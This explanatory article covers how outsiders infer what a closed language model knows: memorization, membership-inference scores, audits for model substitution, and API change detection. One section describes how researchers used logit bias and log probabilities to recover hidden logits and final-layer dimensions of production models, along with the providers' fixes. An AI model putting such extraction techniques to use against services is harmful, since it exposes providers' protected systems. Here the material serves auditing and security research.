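# Inferring what a closed generative model knows from queries alone

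## What it means for a model to know something, and what queries can show

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. A developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, mostly from the web, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network. Some developers publish the weights. Others keep them private and let the public use the model only through an app or a programming interface. Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini are closed in this sense.

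People outside the developer have reasons to ask what a closed model has learned. A newspaper may suspect that the developer copied its archive, and a regulator may want to find out whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Usually they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, which is called query access or black-box access. What they can learn this way depends partly on what they mean by "know". The word is hard to define, so it helps to begin with what the model computes.

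### From tokens to the probability of a text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but a 12-word German title becomes 27 tokens in an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, a model with a toy vocabulary of four words is given the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

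To write text, the system picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the phrase, and computes a new distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in 100 and "that" about 8 times. Sampling is the usual choice, often with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Someone who asks a chatbot a question once has therefore seen a single draw, and asking again may give a different answer.

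The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. After "all", the toy model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. These products shrink quickly as the text gets longer. A 50-token passage has a probability of about 0.005 if each token has probability 0.9, and about one in a quadrillion if each has probability 0.5. Researchers therefore mostly add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. A model's loss on a text is the average negative log probability of its tokens, so a low loss means that the model predicted the text well.

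A tester who can see token probabilities can measure the probability of a passage without having the model generate it, by feeding the passage in and reading the probability the model assigns to each successive token. A tester who sees only generated text has to sample repeatedly and count how often the passage appears. A passage with a probability of 0.005 needs about 600 samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and counting is infeasible for a passage with a probability of one in a quadrillion.

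A model also acquires factual knowledge by learning to predict text. To predict how the sentence "*A Room of One's Own* was written by" continues, it has to make "Virginia Woolf" probable, and training adjusts the weights until it does. The model answers questions by prediction too. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" it gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The production model, which is the version customers use, also has a system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's text) and often has filters on its inputs and outputs. An outsider who queries the model therefore sees the combined effect of the training, the system prompt and any filters.

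### Forms of access

| Form of access | What the tester gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Generated text | Asking questions, prompting for passages, estimating probabilities by repeated sampling |
| Logprob | Text, plus the log probabilities of some tokens | Scoring a text or an answer with far fewer queries |
| Fine-tuning interface | A way to train the model further on chosen examples, without seeing its weights | Bringing out abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
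| White-box | Weights and internal activations | Reading internal states, using gradients to search for revealing inputs |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal test results | Looking up whether a text was in the data |

The last two terms follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took the black, grey and white boxes from software testing and added its own outside-the-box category. Outside-the-box access doesn't belong on the same scale as the other three, because an auditor could have the complete training records without being able to query the model.

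Researchers disagree about what counts as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning needs close to white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom training objective as white-box. They also class access to the model's raw reasoning as black-box, whereas Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, class it as grey-box and include access to the training data in white-box access. So calling a test "grey-box" means little unless the reader also knows what the interface returned.

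Query results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Brundage and colleagues list production models separately from versions with minimal safeguards, though both can be accessed through the same text-only interface. When a production model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot easily tell whether it is refusing or does not know the answer. Testing a version without refusal training removes most of that doubt.

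*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. Casper and colleagues object that the space of possible inputs is too vast to cover, so the results depend on which inputs the evaluator tried. Both points seem right, since the evidence concerns outputs the tester has seen and the objection concerns those the tester has not.

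### Four questions about one news article

In an invented example, a local paper, the *Harwick Courier*, runs a 600-word report in March that inspectors have closed the Tarn Street bridge after finding 14 cracked bolts. The editor asks whether a certain chatbot "knows" the article. The question could mean any of four things.

- Was the article in the training data? This is a question about a dataset, and membership inference is the attempt to answer it from the model's behaviour. A text that was in the data is a member, and one that was not is a non-member.
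- Has the model memorized it? Memorization means that the weights encode this particular text, and the sign of it is a probability too high for general predictability to explain.
- Can anyone extract it? Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorized text exactly or nearly so.
- Does the model hold the fact, or the skill, that the article conveys?

A text can be a member of the training data without being detectably memorized. If the developer's crawler picked up the article once, among trillions of tokens, the model may assign its sentences no higher probability than those of a similar *Courier* report published after training ended. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found a real case in the book *Killer Instinct*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama models. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage of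 the book with Llama 3.1 70B and compared the scores with those of a later book by the same author. Only one passage scored above the later book's highest score.

Now suppose that dozens of other sites reprinted the article. Given its first 50 tokens, the model assigns the next 50 a probability of one in a trillion. If comparable articles from after the training cutoff never get above 10⁻²⁰, that probability is at least a hundred million times higher than theirs, and memorization is the natural explanation. But a tester would need about three trillion attempts for a 95% chance of extracting the passage. Cooper and colleagues measured the same difference between memorization and extraction in *The Da Vinci Code*. By their comparison, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of the book, but 100,000 attempts per passage would reliably produce only 12.3% of it word for word. They reserve the term "extractable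 memorization" for text that passes both the comparison and the extraction test.

Definitions of extraction differ in how much help the tester may give and how many tries are allowed, so the claim that a text "can be extracted" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one is meant. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) collects several definitions. Under one, a passage is extractable if some prompt built without access to the training data produces it. A stricter one gives the model the preceding *k* tokens of the original and requires it to produce the rest verbatim. Under a third, (*n*, *p*)-discoverable extraction, the passage must appear at least once in *n* samples with probability at least *p*.

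In a different version of the story, the *Courier* blocks crawlers and the developer never collects the article. The chatbot still correctly says that inspectors found 14 cracked bolts, because a television station and the town council also reported the closure. The model has learned the fact without being trained on the article's text. The correct answer is therefore almost no evidence for the editor's copyright complaint, but it is sufficient for someone who only wants to know what the model can tell people.

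Conversely, a model can complete a sentence from its training data and then fail a plain question about it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two abilities with definitions that can be tested without access to the weights. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the fact in at least one of two tasks that give it the original text leading up to that fact. It *knows* the fact if it answers all four of a set of questions, two asking in one direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in the other (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). To pass a task or question, the model must be right in more than half of its gradable responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without written-out reasoning. For a good share of the facts,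 then, both yes and no are defensible answers to whether the model knows them.

### Judging a test by its errors

An outsider who cannot inspect the training data needs a statistical test to judge whether it included a particular article, and any such test makes some mistakes. The test starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the evidence has to overcome. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines this hypothesis with a thought experiment. The developer has collected the article and tosses a coin to decide whether to keep it in the dataset before training. The null hypothesis is that the article was removed. The tester computes a score, such as the model's loss on the article, and rejects the null hypothesis if a score like that would rarely occur when the model is trained without the article.

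Two rates describe how well this works. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the test wrongly flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it correctly flags. Suppose a test gives four members the scores 9, 8, 6 and 4, and four non-members the scores 7, 5, 3 and 2. If it flags scores of 6 or higher, it flags three of the four members (TPR 75%) and one of the four non-members (FPR 25%). Raising the threshold to 8 cuts the TPR to 50% and the FPR to zero, although zero out of four is weak evidence that the FPR would stay at zero for four thousand non-members.

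The AUC sums up performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The eight articles make 16 such pairs, and the member scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A test can have a respectable AUC and still be too unreliable to act on. In an archive of 10,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data, a test with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5% would flag 60 members and 495 non-members, so about nine in ten of its accusations would be false. A test with a TPR of only 20% but an FPR of 0.1% would flag 20 members and about 10 non-members. The second test would miss far more members, but it would be a much better basis for an accusation. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*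 that researchers should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that measure.

The same counting of pairs can measure factual knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) take a question, list correct answers and plausible but wrong ones, and compute how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. If the correct answers are two phrasings of "Paris" and the wrong answers are five other cities, there are ten pairs, and the result is 0.9 if nine are in the right order. Scores from a classifier that reads the model's internal activations may give a higher result than scores from token probabilities.

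### Why a success counts for more than a failure

If the chatbot produces the *Courier*'s 600 words from a prompt that contained none of them, the model had memorized them, which means the article or a near-copy was in the training data. Neither inference works in reverse, because most texts in the training data leave no trace that a tester can detect, and much memorized text never appears in any output.

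A success is good evidence of knowledge only if a model without that knowledge would rarely achieve it. A capable model will repeat a paragraph given in the prompt whether or not it saw that paragraph in training, as Cooper and colleagues confirmed with thousands of passages of each kind. Similarly, a right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question is weak evidence, because random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

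Failures are harder to interpret. Gekhman and colleagues asked three small open models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, a classifier using the model's internal activations ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in the 1,000 samples. Anyone with text-only access would have concluded that the model did not know the answer.

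It is less clear that no query could have found those answers. The experiment used one phrasing per question, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that such hidden knowledge may be retrievable with the right prompt or context. In their tests, letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but did not know directly. On that view, a thousand failed samples of one question are weak evidence about what a different procedure would find. A null result is stronger evidence only when the tester can show how often the same procedure finds knowledge that the model does have.

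## Checking which model answers and reading its probabilities

Suppose the *Courier*'s editor asks the chatbot about the Tarn Street bridge and it quotes a sentence from the article. If the chatbot has web search, it may have fetched the article a second earlier, and the quotation would not be evidence of what the model learned in training. So before running any test, the editor needs to find out what is producing the answers. The editor then needs to check whether the interface returns anything besides text, because that determines which tests are practical.

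### What is behind the interface

A programming interface usually gives the tester more control than an app does. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, lists web search and file search as tools that the tester adds to a request. The tester can also ask for the sources of any search. If the tester adds no tools, they can be fairly confident that the answer came from the model rather than from a search.

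The model name in a request may not specify exactly which model answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Identifiers that include a date are safer where the developer offers them. OpenAI also runs classifiers that check GPT-5.6's answers for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the model writes them, and these can pause or block an answer. A blank reply may therefore come from a classifier rather than the model.

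The system prompt can change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. For all these reasons, a tester should save the exact model identifier, the date, the settings, the tools and the complete response for every query. Without these records, nobody can tell later which system the results describe.

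### Catching a substituted model

Many customers reach a model through a relay, a company that resells access to other companies' models. A relay can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and the customer sees only text either way. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for this situation that needs only text.

The audit uses questions near the edge of what the advertised model knows, which that model answers the same way nearly every time and other models often answer differently. The answer can be wrong, provided the model repeats it. Common questions don't distinguish models because most models answer them alike, and a model's answers to very obscure questions vary from one attempt to the next. In tests on four models, each model matched its own recorded answers to questions near the edge of its knowledge 84–93% of the time, and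 the other models matched them 44–79% of the time. With very obscure questions, the models matched their own answers only 39–45% of the time.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The auditor asks the developer's official endpoint (the address that serves the model) to propose little-known items with numerical values. The auditor then asks about each item again under varied prompts and settings, and keeps the questions whose answers stay the same.
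2. The auditor puts the kept questions to the official endpoint once more and counts how often it disagrees with its own stored answers. The 99% upper confidence limit on that rate becomes the allowance for noise.
3. The auditor sends the questions to the relay and flags it if so many mismatches would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the allowed rate.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the auditors kept 224 questions, and the official endpoint gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of them, or about three. The upper confidence limit on that rate is about 4.4%, or about ten mismatches. A relay that answers all 224 questions is flagged if it has at least 16 mismatches (7%). In a field test, one relay failed with a mismatch rate of 13.4%, and another passed with 5.4%.

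Fang and colleagues tested the audit on 16 production endpoints from eight model families. It caught all 155 substitutions that they counted as economically relevant, meaning that the substitute was in the same price tier as the advertised model or a lower one. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials in which the advertised model was answering, or in 28 later trials on a larger set of models. Because there were only 44 such trials, these results are compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 7%.

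A test with altered settings gives better evidence that the audit does not wrongly flag honest relays. Relays often add their own system prompt or retrieved documents, which changes the wording of the answers without changing the model. Under six such configurations, the audit caught all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the 30 honest endpoints. An earlier method that compares the overall distribution of responses also caught all 60, but flagged 29 of the 30 honest endpoints.

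Partial substitution is harder to catch. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the audit detected it 95% of the time only once a budget model handled 15–34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A substitute of the same class as the advertised model had to handle 22–55% of requests.

Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six real relay platforms and flagged seven, six of them advertised as Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two price levels, they flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. This pattern would be expected if some relays were substituting cheaper models, but the test shows only that the answers differ from the official ones by more than the allowance. The method also needs a trusted official endpoint to compare against, and a relay that recognized the questions could evade the test by passing them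 to the genuine model.

This kind of audit is cheap enough to run routinely. Generating the questions for six flagship models cost $7.07, and a single audit of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the study, cost about $0.67. An audit is well worth running before weeks of testing a model through a third party.

### Watching for changes during a test

Even the right model may change partway through a study. Chauvin and colleagues built a much more sensitive test for such changes, but it works only where the interface returns log probabilities. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because each request shares hardware with other traffic and may go to a different machine. The test therefore computes each token's average log probability in an earlier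 and a later batch of responses, then averages the absolute differences between the batches. Finally, it shuffles the responses between the two batches many times to see how often chance alone gives a difference that large.

A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model alter all its weights, and so affect its predictions for any input. On 290 modified versions of five small open models, the method distinguished modified models from the originals with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for comparing answers to 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the one-letter prompt and $332 with the algebra questions. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, but all the methods struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights.

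Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any. Two replied that they could not share details, and two did not reply. The threshold for reporting a change was strict, though, requiring a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a month-long test would have about a 7% chance of spanning one. Of the suspected changes, 34 were to open-weight models hosted by various companies, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

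A change in the log probabilities may come from new weights, a new system prompt or new hardware, and the test does not distinguish between these causes. Such a change is best treated as a signal to pause and repeat some earlier queries. The knowledge questions are better for deciding whether a different model is answering, because they still work when the system prompt or hardware changes.

### Which services return probabilities

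Most services return only text. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities when asked, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These endpoints served models including GPT-4.1, all the available xAI models, and many open-weight models.

That survey dates from 2025, and the newest closed models are less open in this respect. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no log probabilities. OpenAI still lists GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, so some of its older models are easier to examine than its best ones.

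Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that log probabilities had worked on previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then stopped. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and that log probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in the first thread had lost them there too.

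Anthropic's interface for Claude has traditionally returned text without probabilities, and Anthropic was not among the ten providers that Chauvin and colleagues monitored. A tester should plan for text-only access to Claude unless a trial request shows otherwise.

A trial request is a good idea because the interfaces don't always behave as documented. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that one form of request succeeded but silently left out the log probabilities. Another form worked on GPT-5.1 but gave a server error on GPT-5.2. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on the same forum, a user got an empty list whenever the request also specified a fixed output format.

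### What the top few probabilities show

A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.82 means a probability of 0.44. For the toy model's continuations of "So long and thanks for", an interface that returns the top two log probabilities would give −0.82 for "all" and −1.11 for "the". The tester would learn that "your" and "that" share the remaining 0.23, but not how they divide it. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, so an interface that returns the top 5 or 20 shows the tester only the most probable few.

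A second limitation matters more for testing whether a model has memorized a passage. Current commercial interfaces generally report log probabilities only for tokens the model generates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, note that OpenAI's interface could once also report them for prompt tokens, so a tester could score a whole passage in one request. OpenAI removed that option. The tester now has to send the first token and look up the second among the likely continuations, then send the first two and look up the third, and so on, which takes about 50 requests for a 50-token passage. Whenever the passage's next token is not among the few most likely continuations reported, the tester gets only an upper limit on its probability. A chat model may also respond to the fragment instead of continuing it, in which case the probabilities are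 for the start of its reply.

### How researchers recovered the hidden numbers

In 2024 two research teams showed that a few log probabilities per request could reveal far more than providers had intended. Both used a setting called logit bias. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then computes probabilities from these scores. Logit bias lets the caller add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to stop the model from using a certain word. OpenAI allowed values from −100 to 100.

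To find the score of an unlikely token, Carlini and colleagues added a large bias to it, which pushed it into the top five tokens that the interface reported. They compared it with a reference token, the one that was most likely without any bias. Suppose that with a bias of 100, the unlikely token's log probability is 93 higher than the reference token's. Without the bias it would be 7 lower, so the unlikely token is about 1/1,100 as likely as the reference token. Each request can test four tokens, because the reference token must also be in the top five. Recovering the entire distribution for one prompt therefore takes about 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

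An observer can then use the complete distributions to work out the size of the model's final layer. Just before producing its scores, the model represents its input as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. One Llama model, for example, turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits. If a model had a hidden dimension of one and a vocabulary of three words, its logits might always be multiples of (2, −1, 3). After seeing one set of logits, an observer would know that every other set is a multiple of it. In a model with hidden dimension *h*, every set of logits is a weighted sum of *h* fixed sets.

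Carlini and colleagues collected the logits for more and more random prompts until any new set was a linear combination of earlier ones. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden dimension is 2,048, this procedure gave an estimate of 2,047. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's older models ada and babbage, and recovered the whole final matrix of both, up to an unknown linear transformation, for under $20. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

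Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the same number at 4,096. Their measurements pointed to 4,600–4,650, but they guessed 4,096 because hidden dimensions are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would push the measured value up.

The hidden dimension is a clue to a model's size but doesn't show whether the model was trained on a particular article. The complete distribution is more useful for studying what a model knows, because it includes the probability of a correct answer even when that answer ranks 3,000th. The first stage takes many requests, but Finlayson and colleagues estimated that each later distribution would take about 800 instead of 25,000, because a few thousand logits determine all the others.

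The same mathematics can help identify a model, because the final matrix determines which combinations of logits are possible, and these differ even between successive training checkpoints. If the logits change but stay within the old set of combinations, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or a part of the model other than the final layer. Logits outside that set mean the final layer has changed.

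Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both modified their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested was to forbid combining logit bias with log probabilities in one request. A tester could still recover the logits with logit bias alone, by repeatedly adjusting the bias until one token overtakes another, but the best version of this method took 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 before. Removing logit bias would stop every method either team knew of.

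Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should keep such access, since it lets customers check what they are being served and is not enough to copy the model. Their argument has some force, because the restrictions protect trade secrets of only modest value and remove one of the few precise measurements available to outsiders. The loss of log probabilities on newer models may have other causes, however. OpenAI's guide links it to reasoning, and the reply on Google's forum gave no reason.

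### Estimating probabilities from text alone

Without log probabilities, the tester has to estimate a word's probability by counting how often it appears in repeated samples. If the word appears in *k* of *n* samples, the estimate is *k*/*n*, with a typical error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true probability.

Suppose the word "cracked" has a 2% probability of coming next. The chance that it appears in none of 10 samples is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Even 100 samples will miss it about 13% of the time, and a tester who never sees it in 100 samples can conclude only that its probability is likely below 3%. With 1,000 samples, the estimate will usually fall between 1.1% and 2.9%. Getting an estimate between 1.8% and 2.2% in 95% of attempts takes about 19,000 samples. An interface that returned the top 20 log probabilities would probably give the figure in one request.

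Estimating a passage's probability by counting how often the model produces the whole passage is impractical for text like the earlier example of 50 tokens with probability 0.5 each. It takes far fewer requests to estimate each token's probability separately, by sending the text before it and counting how often the model produces the right token next. With 100 samples at each of the 50 positions, or 5,000 requests in total, the estimate for the whole passage would usually be within a factor of four of the true probability.

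This works only if every token is reasonably likely. A token with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 100 samples about 90% of the time, and a single missing token makes the estimate for the whole passage zero. The tester then has only an upper limit on the passage's probability. This is most likely to happen with names and numbers, such as the 14 bolts in the *Courier*'s report, if the model has not memorized the text.

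The cost also rises steeply with length, because each request must include all the preceding text. The *Courier*'s 600 words come to about 800 tokens, so the average request contains about 400 tokens. At the GPT-4.1 price that Chauvin and colleagues used, $3 per million input tokens, one pass over the article would cost roughly as follows.

| What the interface returns | Requests | Input tokens | Input cost |
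|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities for the prompt's own tokens | 1 | 800 | Under 1 cent |
| Top log probabilities for generated tokens | 800 | 320,000 | About $1 |
| Text only, with 100 samples per position | 80,000 | 32 million | About $96 |

A newspaper could afford $96 to check one article. Checking 1,000 articles, along with 1,000 comparable ones that the model cannot have seen, would cost about $192,000 and take 160 million requests.

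The counts also don't always measure the model's own probabilities. Services often discard the least likely tokens before sampling, using a setting called top-p. At a top-p of 0.98, the system samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 98% of the probability, so a word in the last 2% will never appear, however many samples the tester takes. One developer in the GPT-5.2 thread believed that OpenAI had been imposing this value. For GPT-6 models with reasoning switched on, OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove both the temperature and top-p settings, so the tester cannot choose them. Such a model also writes out hidden reasoning before it answers. This reasoning differs from one request to the next, so the count gives an average over many lines of reasoning.

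In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether a service is running a stolen model. The test needs the top log probabilities, and they call this kind of verification infeasible if the service returns only text. Fang and colleagues' audit shows that a tester can settle some questions about a model's identity without probabilities, by comparing short answers. Some tests for training data likewise score the generated text directly, without estimating the probability of every token.

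## Scoring whether a text was in the training data

Training changes a model's weights so that it predicts its training texts better. A membership score is a number computed from the model's responses to a text, and it should differ between texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't. The main difficulty is that some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. A weather forecast made of stock phrases will usually have a lower loss than an unusual poem, even if only the poem was in the training data. Most scores are designed to correct for this, and they differ in how much access to the model the correction needs.

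### Scores from log probabilities

A tester who can get the log probability of every token in a text has the widest choice of scores. In this table, *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to token *i* given the tokens before it.

| Score | How to compute it | Members should score | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | *L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*, over all *n* tokens | Low | Nothing |
| Zlib | *L* divided by the text's size after compression | Low | Nothing |
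| Neighbour | *L* minus the average loss of slightly altered copies | Low | A second model to alter the text |
| Min-K% | Average of log *pᵢ* over the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities | High | Nothing |
| Min-K%++ | The same average, with (log *pᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*)/σ*ᵢ* in place of log *pᵢ* | High | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| ReCaLL | Average log probability after a prefix of non-members, divided by the average without the prefix | High | Known non-members |

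Zlib is a file-compression program. Repetitive text has a low loss in any model, but it also compresses to a small size, so dividing the loss by that size keeps the text from being mistaken for training data. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes the neighbour score as using a separate language model to replace some of the words. If the tested model gives "14 cracked bolts" a much higher probability than "14 damaged bolts" and similar variants, it may have learned the exact wording.

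Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They hypothesized that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable words, and that a text from the training data contains fewer. They tried five values of *k* on one model and found that 20 worked best.

Suppose the text is "Inspectors closed the Tarn Street bridge over 14 cracked bolts", each word is one token, and a model that has never seen the sentence gives the words these invented probabilities:

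| Word | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| closed | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Tarn | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Street | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| bridge | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| over | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 14 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| cracked | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| bolts | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The log probabilities add up to −31.36, so the loss is 3.14. With *k* at 20, Min-K% uses only the two least likely words, "Tarn" and "14", and the score is −6.56. If training on the article raises the probability of "Tarn" to 0.01 and "14" to 0.02 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the loss falls to 2.68, a change of 15%. The Min-K% score rises to −4.61, a change of 30%. The Min-K% score changes more because it leaves out the words that any model would predict fairly well.

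One flaw in Min-K% is that it treats a probability of 0.08 as equally surprising wherever it occurs. *Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for the other words the model considered likely at that point. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula, the score is the token's log probability minus μ, divided by σ, where μ is the average log probability of a token drawn from the model's own distribution and σ is the standard deviation. For the toy model's continuations of "So long and thanks for", μ is −1.21 and σ is 0.53, so "all" scores 0.7 and "that", which has a probability of 0.08, scores −2.5. If the model had spread its probability over dozens of plausible words, a word with a probability of 0.08 would score above zero. With an interface that returns only the top 20 tokens, a tester can only approximate μ and σ.

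ReCaLL measures how the text's probability changes when several known non-members come before it. The method relies on this prefix lowering the probability of members more than that of non-members. If the average log probability is −3.1 without the prefix and −3.4 with it, the score is −3.4/−3.1, or about 1.10. *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) points out that the original implementation took its prefixes from the benchmark's own non-members. A real tester may not have any known non-members to use.

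Early results looked promising. On Wikipedia articles, Shi and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for the loss. On book passages, tested with a version of GPT-3, the figures were 0.88 and 0.84. Longer texts and larger models gave better results. However, the members in these tests were older than the non-members, so the results may partly reflect the difference in date.

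*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed such differences by using open models whose developers had published the training data, its order and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Because the order is random, the texts a model saw before a checkpoint resemble those it saw afterwards, but only the earlier ones are members for that checkpoint. On five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and ReCaLL all had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. The standard error was about 0.013, so none did measurably better than guessing.

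Membership in the training data may be easier to detect for some kinds of text. *ReCaLL* (2024) reports that, with a 12-billion-parameter model, the loss had an AUC of 0.74 on GitHub code and 0.51 to 0.54 on Wikipedia, general web pages and medical papers. An editor testing a news report should expect results near the lower figures.

### Reference models and the likelihood ratio attack

A single threshold on the loss does not account for how much texts differ in difficulty. In their 2021 paper on membership inference, Carlini and colleagues tested such a threshold on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It classified 60% of the images correctly. But of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, so the loss was much better for ruling out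 membership than for establishing it.

Their alternative, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), compares the loss with what is normal for that particular text. For a language model it works like this:

1. The tester trains many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large dataset. About half of these models have then seen any given text.
2. The tester computes every reference model's loss on the text.
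3. The tester fits one normal curve to the losses of the models that saw the text and another to the losses of those that didn't.
4. The tester computes the target model's loss on the text.
5. The score is the height of the "seen" curve at that loss, divided by the height of the "unseen" curve. A score well above 1 suggests membership.

Suppose that reference models trained on the *Courier*'s article have an average loss of 2.9 on it, those not trained on it average 3.1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 2.95, the score is 2.7. If every text behaved like this, the test's AUC would be about 0.92. But if training on the article lowers the average only from 3.10 to 3.08, the same loss gives a score of 1.3, and the AUC would be about 0.56.

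A version of LiRA that takes less compute uses only reference models that have not seen the text, and computes how rarely such a model would have a loss as low as the target model's. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was at most 20% lower than that of the full version. Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA on a small GPT-2 language model trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences. At the same FPR, LiRA had a TPR of 1.4%, while using the loss alone gave 0.1%, the same as guessing.

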